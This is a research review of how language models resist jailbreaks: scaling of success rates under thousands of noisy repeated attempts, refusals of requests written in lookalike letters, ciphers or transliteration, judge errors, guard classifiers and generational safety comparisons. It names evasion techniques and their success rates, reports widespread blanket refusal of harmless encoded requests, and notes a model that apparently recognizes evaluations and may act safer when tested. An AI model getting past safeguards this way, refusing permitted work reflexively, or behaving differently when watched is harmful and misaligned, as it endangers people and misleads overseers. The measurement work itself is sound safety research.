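The two OpenAI models have the same a, so the formula gives both an ASR of 2.6% on the first noisy attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o mini never complied with 8 of the 159 requests, and GPT-4o never complied with 18. The Gemini models also have nearly the same a, and Flash never complied with 58 requests and Pro with 80. In both pairs, the ASR starts at about the same level but rises more slowly for the presumably larger model. Halving −log(ASR), which at high success rates roughly halves the share of requests still refused, takes 4.1 times as many attempts on GPT-4o mini, 5.8 times as many on GPT-4o, 9.9 on Gemini Flash and 15 on Gemini Pro.

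This is the best evidence in the data that larger models resist repetition better, but it is weak. Feng and colleagues' uncertainty formulas give a standard error of about 0.04 for an exponent of 0.4 measured on 159 requests, even with unlimited attempts. The gap of 0.10 between the OpenAI models is about twice the standard error of a difference, and the gap between the Gemini models is half as large. If size had no effect, the gaps in two pairs would still be in the same direction half the time.

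In the Claude pair, by contrast, the smaller model was more resistant, if tiers reflect size. Claude 3 Opus belonged to the highest tier of its generation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a middle-tier model from a later release. Sonnet has both the larger a and the smaller b. Its newer training could easily explain this difference, so the pair is poor evidence about size.

The models also differ in how often a successful noisy copy works again. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful copies again, the share of harmful answers was 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Claude 3 Opus, 24% for GPT-4o and 26% for GPT-4o mini, and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 16% for Flash. These rates differ by at most two percentage points between models from the same developer but by up to a factor of three between developers, so the cause has little to do with a model's tier.

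The curves also depend on sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, Claude 3 Opus's final ASR was only 0.7 points lower than in the table, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 27.7 points lower. A comparison at that temperature would have made Gemini 1.5 Pro look far more resistant.

### Whether the slopes are similar

Hughes and colleagues concluded that b is consistent across many models, while the starting level varies greatly. Feng and colleagues write that the slope varies substantially with the attack, the model and the judge, and that nobody can know it in advance. The two papers partly describe different comparisons, because Hughes and colleagues used one method of repeated noise and one judging procedure throughout, whereas Feng and colleagues also changed the attack and the judge.

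They also seem to differ on how much variation counts as similar. The largest b in the table is less than twice the smallest, but the formula implies first-attempt rates from 0.18% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 7.2% for Claude 3 Opus, a factor of about 40. The lines therefore look roughly parallel and far apart on a logarithmic chart.

But modest differences in slope have large effects after thousands of attempts. According to the formula, Gemini 1.5 Pro reaches an ASR of 55% at 10,000 attempts and GPT-4o reaches 91%. Gemini would reach 71% if only its starting level were changed to GPT-4o's, and 85% if only its slope were changed instead. So at 10,000 attempts, the difference in slope matters more than the difference in starting level, even though it looks smaller on the chart.

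The two coefficients may not be independent either. If the exponent rises as attempts accumulate, as Biroli's work on internal noise suggests, more of the first 10,000 attempts on a model that rarely fails will fall on the early, flat part of its curve. A straight-line fit would then give that model a small b only because it started out safer. The table fits this pattern, with a correlation of −0.75 between a and b, although six models are too few to be sure. But starting level cannot explain the difference in b between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because their values of a are equal.

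The choice of judge can also change how two models compare. The table gives the ASRs that Feng and colleagues measured after 1,000 noisy attempts on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench Classifier | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| LLM Classifier | 88.6% | 88.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini was 5 points safer than Llama according to one judge and practically tied with it according to the other. The ranking also depends on the attack. Llama was safer against an attack that rewrites requests, according to both judges, but GPT-4.1-mini was far safer against an attack trained on a closely related Llama model.

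Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the slopes under the HarmBench judge. GPT-4.1-mini went from 83.3% at 200 attempts to 92.6% at 1,000, which gives an exponent of about 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B went from 95% at 484 attempts to 97.6% at 1,000, which gives an exponent of about 1.0. That would be a large difference between models under the same noise and judge, but the Llama estimate depends on only about four requests.

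### Llama 3 8B and circuit breaking

Schaeffer and colleagues give no coefficients for Llama 3 8B, whose attack success rate rose faster than any power law because, in their data, the model eventually answered every request. The model's small size may seem to explain this.

The hand-checked results are less clear. Hughes and colleagues report a final attack success rate of 94%, which leaves about ten requests without a harmful answer. Both accounts can be right if the judge flagged a reply to every request and human reviewers then rejected some of them. Each run ended at its first flag, so nobody knows how many more attempts it would have taken to get a harmful answer to those ten requests. If some of them were very hard, the true curve may have been closer to a power law than it looked.

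Within the same model family, the curve can change substantially at a fixed size. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking had a final ASR of 52%, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. This 42-point gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may come from different releases. Hughes and colleagues list Llama 3 8B among the models they tested but call the ordinary model Llama 3.1 8B when they report its result.

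Cygnet, a commercial service that adds circuit breaking and undisclosed defenses to a Llama 3 model, had an ASR of 5% after up to 6,000 noisy attempts. The ASR rose to 67% when the researchers also supplied a tailored system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request). Some of Cygnet's defenses may be filters outside the model. Even leaving Cygnet aside, the results fit the view that safety training matters more than size, since circuit breaking made an 8-billion-parameter model about as resistant as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

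### Barriers and spreads in open models

In Biroli's barrier model, a higher average barrier means a lower success rate on a typical request, and the spread is how widely the barriers vary across requests. The table shows his fits for four models with safety training and one without.

| Model | Average barrier | Spread | Success rate at the average barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
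| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base model | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |

The spread in success rates across requests strongly affects the slope. For about two thirds of requests, the success rate is between 2.7% and 8.0% on the smaller Qwen model and between 0.2% and 7.1% on the larger one. The easier requests therefore succeed about as often on both models, but the harder ones succeed much less often on the larger model.

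With these values, both models would answer about 5% of the requests on a first noisy attempt. After 100 attempts, the smaller model would have answered 97% and the larger one 63%. The exponent at that point would be about 2.4 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. A wide spread keeps the curve shallow because it leaves many requests with very low success rates. At very large N, the rate at which the exponent rises is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so the exponent would rise about ten times more slowly on the larger model.

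Biroli points out that this creates a trade-off for developers. If two models have the same average barrier, the one with the wider spread is safer against someone who tries thousands of times but weaker against someone who tries only a few times, because more of its barriers are low. A small exponent therefore does not always mean a safer model.

These fits do not measure the effect of size, because Biroli tuned the noise separately for each model to bring typical success rates to between 1% and 5%. This tuning is largely why the safety-trained models have similar average barriers. The spread also depends on the noise. On the smaller Qwen model, stronger noise reduced the spread from 1.60 to 0.54, a drop nearly as large as the difference in spread between the two Qwen models.

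One of his additional tests allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because he ran the smaller model at several noise levels, including the nominal level he had used on the larger one. At that level, the smaller model's average barrier was 3.41 and its spread was 0.83, so the larger model still had higher barriers and a shallower curve. This agrees with the OpenAI and Google pairs. But the internal numbers he added noise to can differ in scale between models, so the same nominal level may disturb one model more than the other.

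The other models show no general trend with size. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are almost the same size, yet one has nearly three times the spread of the other. Training has a much clearer effect. Under the same noise, the typical success rate was 49% for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has had no training as an assistant, and 1.2% for the trained version.

### What an exponent can reveal about a model

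Even when two models are tested with the same noise, judge and requests, some of the curve's shape probably comes from the requests rather than the model. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the difficulty rankings of the requests had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, not much higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 between different models. However, the number of attempts needed for the same request still varied a great deal between models.

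An experiment on mathematics shows one way to test the effect of model size properly. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 128 problems with 10,000 independent attempts at each, counting a correct answer as a success. The exponent rose with every increase in size, from 0.194 to 0.370, while the coefficient *a* fell from 8.0 to 4.1. According to the fitted formula, the smallest model would solve 26% of the problems within 10,000 attempts and the largest 87%. The growth curve can therefore change quite regularly with size when models share a family and a set of problems.

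This trend may not hold for refusals, because solving a problem and giving a harmful answer are different kinds of success. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the presumably larger model had the smaller exponent.

The equivalent experiment on refusals would use many sizes of one model family, all from the same generation and with the same safety training. Each model would receive identical noisy copies of the same requests, and one judge with a known error rate would score the replies. The noise would be in the text because it is unclear what identical noise would mean inside different models. The researchers would also need to keep sending copies after the first success, because stopping there distorts the estimated slope. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two ways of estimating b agreed less well on the jailbreak data than on the mathematics data, and they suspect that the stopping rule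 caused the difference.

Biroli instead recommends adjusting the noise until all models have similar success rates. That would be a better way to compare the shapes of the curves, but it would hide any difference in how easily noise affects each model. Testing every model with the same noise would show what the same user could achieve against each one. Researchers could make both comparisons by testing every model at several noise levels.

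Such a test would need more requests than most existing tests use. Feng and colleagues' formulas imply that telling an exponent of 0.40 from one of 0.45 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,000 requests per model. Their simulations suggest that about 50 attempts at each request are nearly as informative as 1,000 for estimating the exponent, so adding requests would help more than adding attempts. Longer runs would still be needed to find out whether the exponent keeps rising.

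The researchers would also have to send each plain request as many times as they send noisy versions of it. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 24% after 500 noisy attempts, but repeating the plain requests unchanged succeeded for about 7% of them.

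## Whether a model that refuses an encoded request has understood it

A model that refuses an encoded request may have decoded it and recognized the harm, or it may have reacted to strange-looking text. A test with only harmful requests cannot distinguish the two. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle text, images and sound, separates them by checking both whether a model refused and whether it identified the intended action and the resulting harm.

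| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | Saw the harm and declined | Saw the harm and answered anyway |
| Did not understand | "Reflexive refusal" | Missed the point of the request |

The benchmark tested nine models this way. The two closed models understood most of the requests, and no open model understood more than about half. The small open models that appear in most studies of model size may therefore be refusing reflexively.

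### The harm gap

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* looks for reflexive refusal by sending harmless requests in the same encoding as the harmful ones. It reports the difference between the two refusal rates:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

The harm gap is 100 points for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and zero for a model that ignores the content, whether it refuses everything or nothing.

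The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmless requests covered the same themes, so a model could not show a large gap between the two sets just by avoiding sensitive topics. The main encoding replaced some ordinary letters with lookalikes from another alphabet and put the text in a template with a notice about the encoding.

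| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The four models' refusal rates span 57 percentage points on plain harmful requests, but only 8 on encoded harmful requests. Four identical models would typically span about 4 by chance. On encoded harmless requests, however, the rates span 69 points.

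With this encoding, Llama refused harmless requests just as often as harmful ones, while Qwen still mostly told them apart. A test with only harmful requests would miss this difference and rank Llama slightly above Qwen. The encoding also raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 1% to 63%. If only harmful requests were tested, Mistral would appear to have become far more careful.

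All four models refused more than 90% of the encoded harmful requests. Because this is close to the maximum, the results don't show whether the encoding makes models treat all requests alike or only raises refusals of harmful ones to that level.

### Separating the template from the encoding

Llama could read the lookalike letters. When the researchers asked each model to decode the requests and restate them, all four succeeded on 88% to 98%. To find out what else could have caused the refusals, the researchers put plain text inside the same template. The loss in harm gap then splits into two parts:

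total loss = (plain gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap)

The first bracket is the effect of the template and the second is the effect of the changed letters. The harm gaps in the table come from a separate run and differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Model | Plain | Template only | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
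| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

For Llama, the template accounts for 67 of the 84 points lost. Adding the template to readable text raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, so most of its blanket refusal was unrelated to decoding. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the changed letters caused the loss. Comparing plain requests only with encoded requests in a template would make both losses look like effects of the encoding.

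A second encoding, which used a bold mathematical alphabet, shows a different cause of blanket refusal. Mistral refused all the harmful and harmless requests, and its decode ability was zero. The researchers report no harm gap for Mistral, because a model that cannot read the requests cannot tell them apart. The other three models read the bold letters perfectly. Llama's harm gap was 18 points, compared with 0 for the lookalike letters, so its blanket refusal depended on the encoding as well as the model.

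### What post-training repaired

Researchers can study training more closely with Tülu 3, because its developers released the model after each of three stages. They trained it first on example replies, then on preferences between pairs of replies, and finally by rewarding answers that a program can check. All three versions have the same size and starting model.

| After training on | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
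|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | 100% | 45% | 55 | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| Preferences | 96% | 17% | 79 | 90% | 61% | 29 |
| Checkable answers | 96% | 16% | 80 | 94% | 48% | 46 |

Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap grew by 25 points on plain requests and 26 on encoded ones. The model became much better at telling encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones, mainly because it refused fewer of the harmless ones. But the encoded gap was still 34 points smaller than the plain gap, compared with 35 points at the start.

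Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94% over the same stages, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Measuring only those refusals would have suggested that two further stages of training had no effect or did slight damage. The result comes from one training recipe, and only the lookalike letters gave reliable figures at every stage.

### Being able to read a request and using what it says

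A model that can decode a request may still not use its meaning when replying, as happened with Qwen3 4B. Bin Safi examined this request by request for Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters, and for English with digits replacing some letters. Models were more likely to refuse harmful requests whose meaning they could identify in a multiple-choice test, but they still refused only 18% of them, compared with 8% of the rest.

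Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its normal script, then sent each model its own rewrite. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and writing style. For Gemma 3 4B on Hindi, they rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for requests originally written in normal Hindi script. The model could refuse these requests, but usually did so only when given the plain text.

Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern on English with digits. It refused 74% of the altered requests directly, but only 42% after decoding them itself, and its decodings were poor. It probably refused many of the altered requests without reading them properly. When Bin Safi suppressed the internal activity behind the model's refusals of plain English, at most one of its 46 refusals of altered requests turned into an answer. Bin Safi concludes that something other than the usual mechanism produced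 those refusals. The model may have been reacting to the odd spelling, and giving it harmless requests in the same spelling would test this.

### Judge error on encoded requests

Some apparent refusals result from how the judge labels replies. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* was instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. Two other models relabeled a sample of the replies and classified 63% and 49% of the supposed refusals as repetitive or irrelevant. With the lookalike letters, Llama repeated the text in 11 of its 100 replies to harmful requests and 26 of its 100 replies to harmless ones. Leaving these out barely changed its harm gap, but on several other encodings repetition distorted the results so much that the researchers discarded those results.

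The researchers also tried a judge that decides only whether a jailbreak succeeded. It wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to plain harmless requests. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of requests the model did not refuse. The judge was detecting whether a model had answered, not whether the answer was harmful, and a test with only harmful requests would not have exposed this. The researchers therefore report no attack success rates.

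In Bin Safi's data, only 116 of the 548 replies that addressed a harmful request contained specific, usable harmful content, so counting all 548 as harmful would have overstated the harm almost fivefold. Judges also disagreed more about replies to altered text. Two judges agreed on whether a reply engaged with the request in 95% of cases for normal Arabic, but only 77% for Arabic in Latin letters. For English, agreement fell from 99% to 80% when digits replaced some letters.

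### How this distorts comparisons of size

A small model that cannot read an encoding always has a low attack success rate, but its refusal rate depends on how it responds to text it can't read. If it declines everything unfamiliar, it looks safer than a larger model that reads the requests and answers a few. If it writes about something else, it looks less safe than the larger model by refusal rate but safer by attack success rate. The two models' safety ranking can therefore reverse without any change in how either model treats requests it understands.

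Other kinds of test also have trouble distinguishing safety from inability. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared related models on requests spread over several images and found that better understanding was associated with a higher attack success rate (ASR), so some models seemed safe because they had not understood the request. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that the refusal rate for requests for insecure code rose from 0% in a model with 3 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion and 100% at 14 billion, and notes that an outside observer can't tell total refusal from inability.

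In Bin Safi's study, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters refused 59% of the harmful Hindi requests written in Latin letters, while the 4-billion model refused 26%. The larger model could turn 97.5% of such requests back into recognizable Hindi, but the smaller one could do this for only 22.5%, so it must have refused many that it could not convert.

Two Qwen3 models allow a fairer comparison because they recovered the meaning of the same Hindi requests about equally often. In the multiple-choice test, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 96.5% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 97.5%. The larger model refused more of the requests (24% against 14%) and also answered more (7.5% against 2%), so it seems to have used the meaning more often when replying, whether to refuse or to help.

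In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B had harm gaps of 0 and 45 points on the lookalike letters, though both were trained from the same base model. Training after the base stage must account for that difference. A researcher comparing two model sizes could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size if the models also differed in their later training. The paper does not measure the effect of size itself, since its four models are all about equally large, and it makes no claim about frontier models.

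### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of models of different sizes on encoded requests needs five measurements.

| Measurement | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Refusals of the same requests in plain form | The effect of the encoding from the model's usual behavior |
| Decode ability | Refusal from failure to read |
| Harmless requests in the same encoding | A reaction to harm from a reaction to the format |
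| Plain text in the same template | The effect of the template from that of the encoding |
| A check of the judge, including on plain harmless requests | The model's behavior from the judge's mistakes |

Researchers should measure a model's ability to decode text by using harmless passages or a test that gives the model no way to refuse. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked commercial models to decode text in four simple ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71% of the harmless texts exactly but only 46% of the harmful instructions. The two sets of texts were not matched, but part of the difference is probably due to refusals, which a researcher could mistake for an inability to decode.

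Few studies include the harmless control, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests in the same disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reviews eleven papers on disguised requests and two benchmarks of excessive refusal, and finds that only Handa and colleagues reported this rate. They also reported how often models decoded the requests. Their success rates were often higher than these decode rates, contrary to the two-factor formula, so either models acted on partly decoded requests or the judge made mistakes. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless prompt, and only to see whether the model could answer it.

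Each of the main size studies is missing something from the list. The Phare benchmark and the tests by Coalson and Hong lack decode rates. The Bin Safi study comes closest to covering the list. It includes plain baselines, reading tests, harmless requests and human checks of the judge, and it has no template to control for. But its reading tests did not cover all three sizes of Gemma 3.

With light noise, a model's ability to decode the request matters less, and there is usually no template. Vega and colleagues used plain requests as a baseline and calibrated their judge against human verdicts, but they compared model sizes only on harmful requests. They added noise to harmless prompts only when testing the adversarially trained Zephyr model. Howe and colleagues' refusal test also measured robustness on harmful questions. In both studies, larger models may have recognized harm more reliably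 or may have been more suspicious of odd text. Measuring the harm gap at each model size would distinguish these explanations.

### Whether blanket refusal is a fault

A developer could reply that the reason for a refusal doesn't matter, because only harmful answers cause harm and a model that refuses every request in lookalike letters gives none. Few people have a legitimate reason to write that way, so refusing all such requests may be sound policy. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes no position on this. For someone choosing between two existing models, the rate of harmful answers in the encodings users are likely to try is the more important figure.

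The reason a model refuses an encoded request helps predict what a larger model will do. If a model refuses because it can't read the encoding, the refusal gives no protection once a model learns to read it. If it refuses because the format is unfamiliar, the refusal may not carry over to another format. Llama and Tülu could both read lookalike letters and the bold alphabet, but Llama refused 99% of harmful requests in lookalike letters and 59% in the bold alphabet, while Tülu's rate fell from 93% to 44%.

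Blanket refusal also does more harm with some kinds of text than with others, because speakers of Arabic and Hindi routinely write in Latin letters online and almost everyone makes typos. Maskey and colleagues treat decoding as a legitimate task in itself, so they count a refusal to decode as a failure even when the hidden text is a harmful instruction.

The same trade-off arises with guards, which are separate models that screen requests. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five guards blocked far fewer harmful requests when these were written as computer code. The fifth blocked 94% either way, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 10% to 61% when those were written as code. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* reports that one guard stopped nearly all encoded attacks, but only by also blocking 96% of harmless encoded requests.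 A more capable guard blocked none of the harmless ones but stopped few attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested stricter screening, in which the guards checked both the decoded request and the text before decoding. The share of harmful requests that got through in at least one of eleven encodings fell to between 43% and 69%. But with most of the guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of a set of harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous.

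## Whether newer generations are less sensitive

Comparing generations can show whether current models are less sensitive to wording, but not why, because a new generation changes training and reasoning as well as size. The comparison also requires using the same test for both generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, says that OpenAI's policies, judges and test sets change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

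### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Heverin's January 2026 comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shows that a single average can leave out relevant information. He took requests for harmful material that each model had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, and sent that model 25 rewordings of each. The requests were for material such as ransom notes and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). The rewordings used role-play, varied the detail, added restrictions, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin sorted the 3,274 replies by hand into refusals, partial help and full help.

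GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each refused about 95% of the reworded requests, GPT-4o slightly more often. Yet 18 of GPT-4o's base requests (27.7%) and 21 of GPT-4.1's (31.8%) had at least one rewording that the model didn't refuse.

The failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. More than two thirds of the base requests never failed in 25 attempts, and among the rest about one rewording in six got through. If every request had failed at the average rate, about two thirds of GPT-4o's base requests and three quarters of GPT-4.1's would have failed at least once. A tester who sent GPT-4o one rewording of each request would expect about three failures and would learn little about which requests were vulnerable.

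Heverin also measured instability with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all replies fall into one category and rises as they spread across categories:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies in category k. Across all replies, the entropy was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1, but for the median base request it was zero on both models. Like the average refusal rate, the pooled entropy does not distinguish failures spread evenly across requests from failures concentrated in a few.

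The table gives the share of rewordings that drew partial or full help, by type of content.

| Content requested | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The type of content mattered more than the type of rewording. The association between rewording and outcome was only 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. A ransom note may be harder to recognize as harmful than working malware because it is ordinary prose. Some of the four categories must contain few base requests, so their exact rates are uncertain, but the categories rank in the same order for both models.

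GPT-4o's small advantage could easily be chance, and most of it comes from partial answers (1.0% against 1.7%). The two models are not successive generations, and the test changed phrasing rather than spelling, so the results are useful here mainly as a reminder that averages can mislead. A new generation could raise its overall refusal rate by improving on requests that models already refused almost every time, without improving on those they were most likely to answer.

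### Published results for 2026 models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several comparisons between 2026 models and their predecessors. These cover ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they are indirect evidence about typos and encodings. The jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives no separate results for misspelled or encoded requests, though the attackers in its tests may have used them among other tactics.

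The largest reported gain comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new robustness training methods.

In October, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. According to the journalist 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol also refused biological requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gains were much smaller. The table adds Anthropic's comparisons, which the company mostly summarizes in words.

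| Newer model | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack jailbreaks | Refused 91.5%, up from 59% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Severe biological threats | Score of 0.980, up from 0.954 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Biological requests with both harmful and legitimate uses | Score of 0.971, up from 0.945 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Usage policy and related safety tests | About the same |
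| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious cyber requests in a coding tool | Much more reliable refusals, but more refusals of harmless requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Recent Claude models | Single harmful requests | Somewhat worse |

Newer models did not always do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly easier to steer with harmful standing instructions. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so its weaker record on harmful requests may partly reflect a greater willingness to answer sensitive requests in general.

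The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. According to the system card, the test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of all possible jailbreaks, but mostly on different ones. If a test included only jailbreaks that defeat the first model, they would succeed every time against it and much less often against the second. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models should be expected to do worse on this set. Half the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Including them tests whether Astra learned more than the specific attacks in its training, but it does not remove the bias against older models.

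Even an unbiased gain would not show lower sensitivity without both models' refusal rates on the same requests in plain form.

OpenAI also tests repeated attempts, with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. A model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate corresponds to 1 − ASR@N. Astra did better than earlier models. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget. Luna is clearly weaker than GPT-6 Sol at developing software exploits (45% against 83% on one test). If Luna is also smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, as its place in the range suggests, its better resistance probably comes from training rather than size.

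The improvement did not continue in GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse in both models and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests, but that this only partly solved the problem.

SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, found a larger lapse before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated variants on November 6. The updated variant without classifiers refused every request. SecureBio describes the variants it tested as sharing the same underlying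 model, so refusals can change almost completely without a change in size or generation.

Newer models may also be better at recognizing tests. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more carefully when it recognizes a test, its published results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. This would affect comparisons between generations if newer models recognize the same test more often.

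### Refusals by the model and blocks by classifiers

When a commercial service also filters requests and answers with classifiers, an attempt succeeds only if the model answers and the classifiers fail to stop it:

P(user gets a harmful answer) = P(model answers) × P(classifiers miss it, given that the model answers)

For example, if a model answers 8% of altered requests and the classifiers miss 5% of those cases, a test of the model alone would record harmful answers to 8% of the requests, while a test of the service would record 0.4%. Developers can therefore make a service much safer without making its model less sensitive to wording.

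OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra left out the production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals. In SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused screening-evasion requests on its own, but every variant with full production safeguards refused all of them throughout the assessment. A tester with access only to the finished service would therefore have missed the early model's low refusal rate.

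Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. If Fable refused more misspelled requests in those fields than Mythos did, the difference would come from the safeguards rather than the model's size or its ability to read typos.

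Classifiers can improve between model releases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique. Even with a 1% miss rate, a user who made many attempts could get some past the classifier, although the model would still have to answer one of them.

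How much typos affect a classifier depends on what the classifier reads. If it reads only the request, it might miss a misspelled one for the same reason the model fails to refuse it. A classifier that reads the answer has an easier task, because a model usually replies in ordinary spelling even when the request contains typos. OpenAI has also added classifiers that examine a model's internal activity. These could in principle detect a harmful request however it is spelled, as long as that activity reflects the request's meaning.

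Services can also respond to repeated attempts. OpenAI says it monitors activity across conversations and applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk. Someone who sends thousands of noisy copies of a harmful request from one account would be easier to notice than someone who sends one. The repeated-noise curves for 2024 models are based on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, which would be false if a service became stricter after the first hundred failures.

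OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The safeguards also interrupted legitimate work, so OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Without figures on blocked harmless requests, the increase does not show that the system recognizes harm better.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

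Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, this helps models follow safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which giving a model more computation for reasoning lowered the attack success rate.

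Reasoning could help with typos because a model can restate a request in plain words before deciding whether to refuse. Bin Safi's experiment with Hindi in Latin letters indirectly supports this, since Gemma 3 4B refused far more often when it received its own rewrite of each request in normal script. But reasoning would help only if the model used its restatement to judge the request, not just to work out an answer.

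Reasoning may also help a model decode an encoded request. As with greater capability, the attack success rate would then rise if reasoning improved decoding by a larger factor than it reduced compliance. If the model could already read the encoding without reasoning, any fall in compliance would make the model safer.

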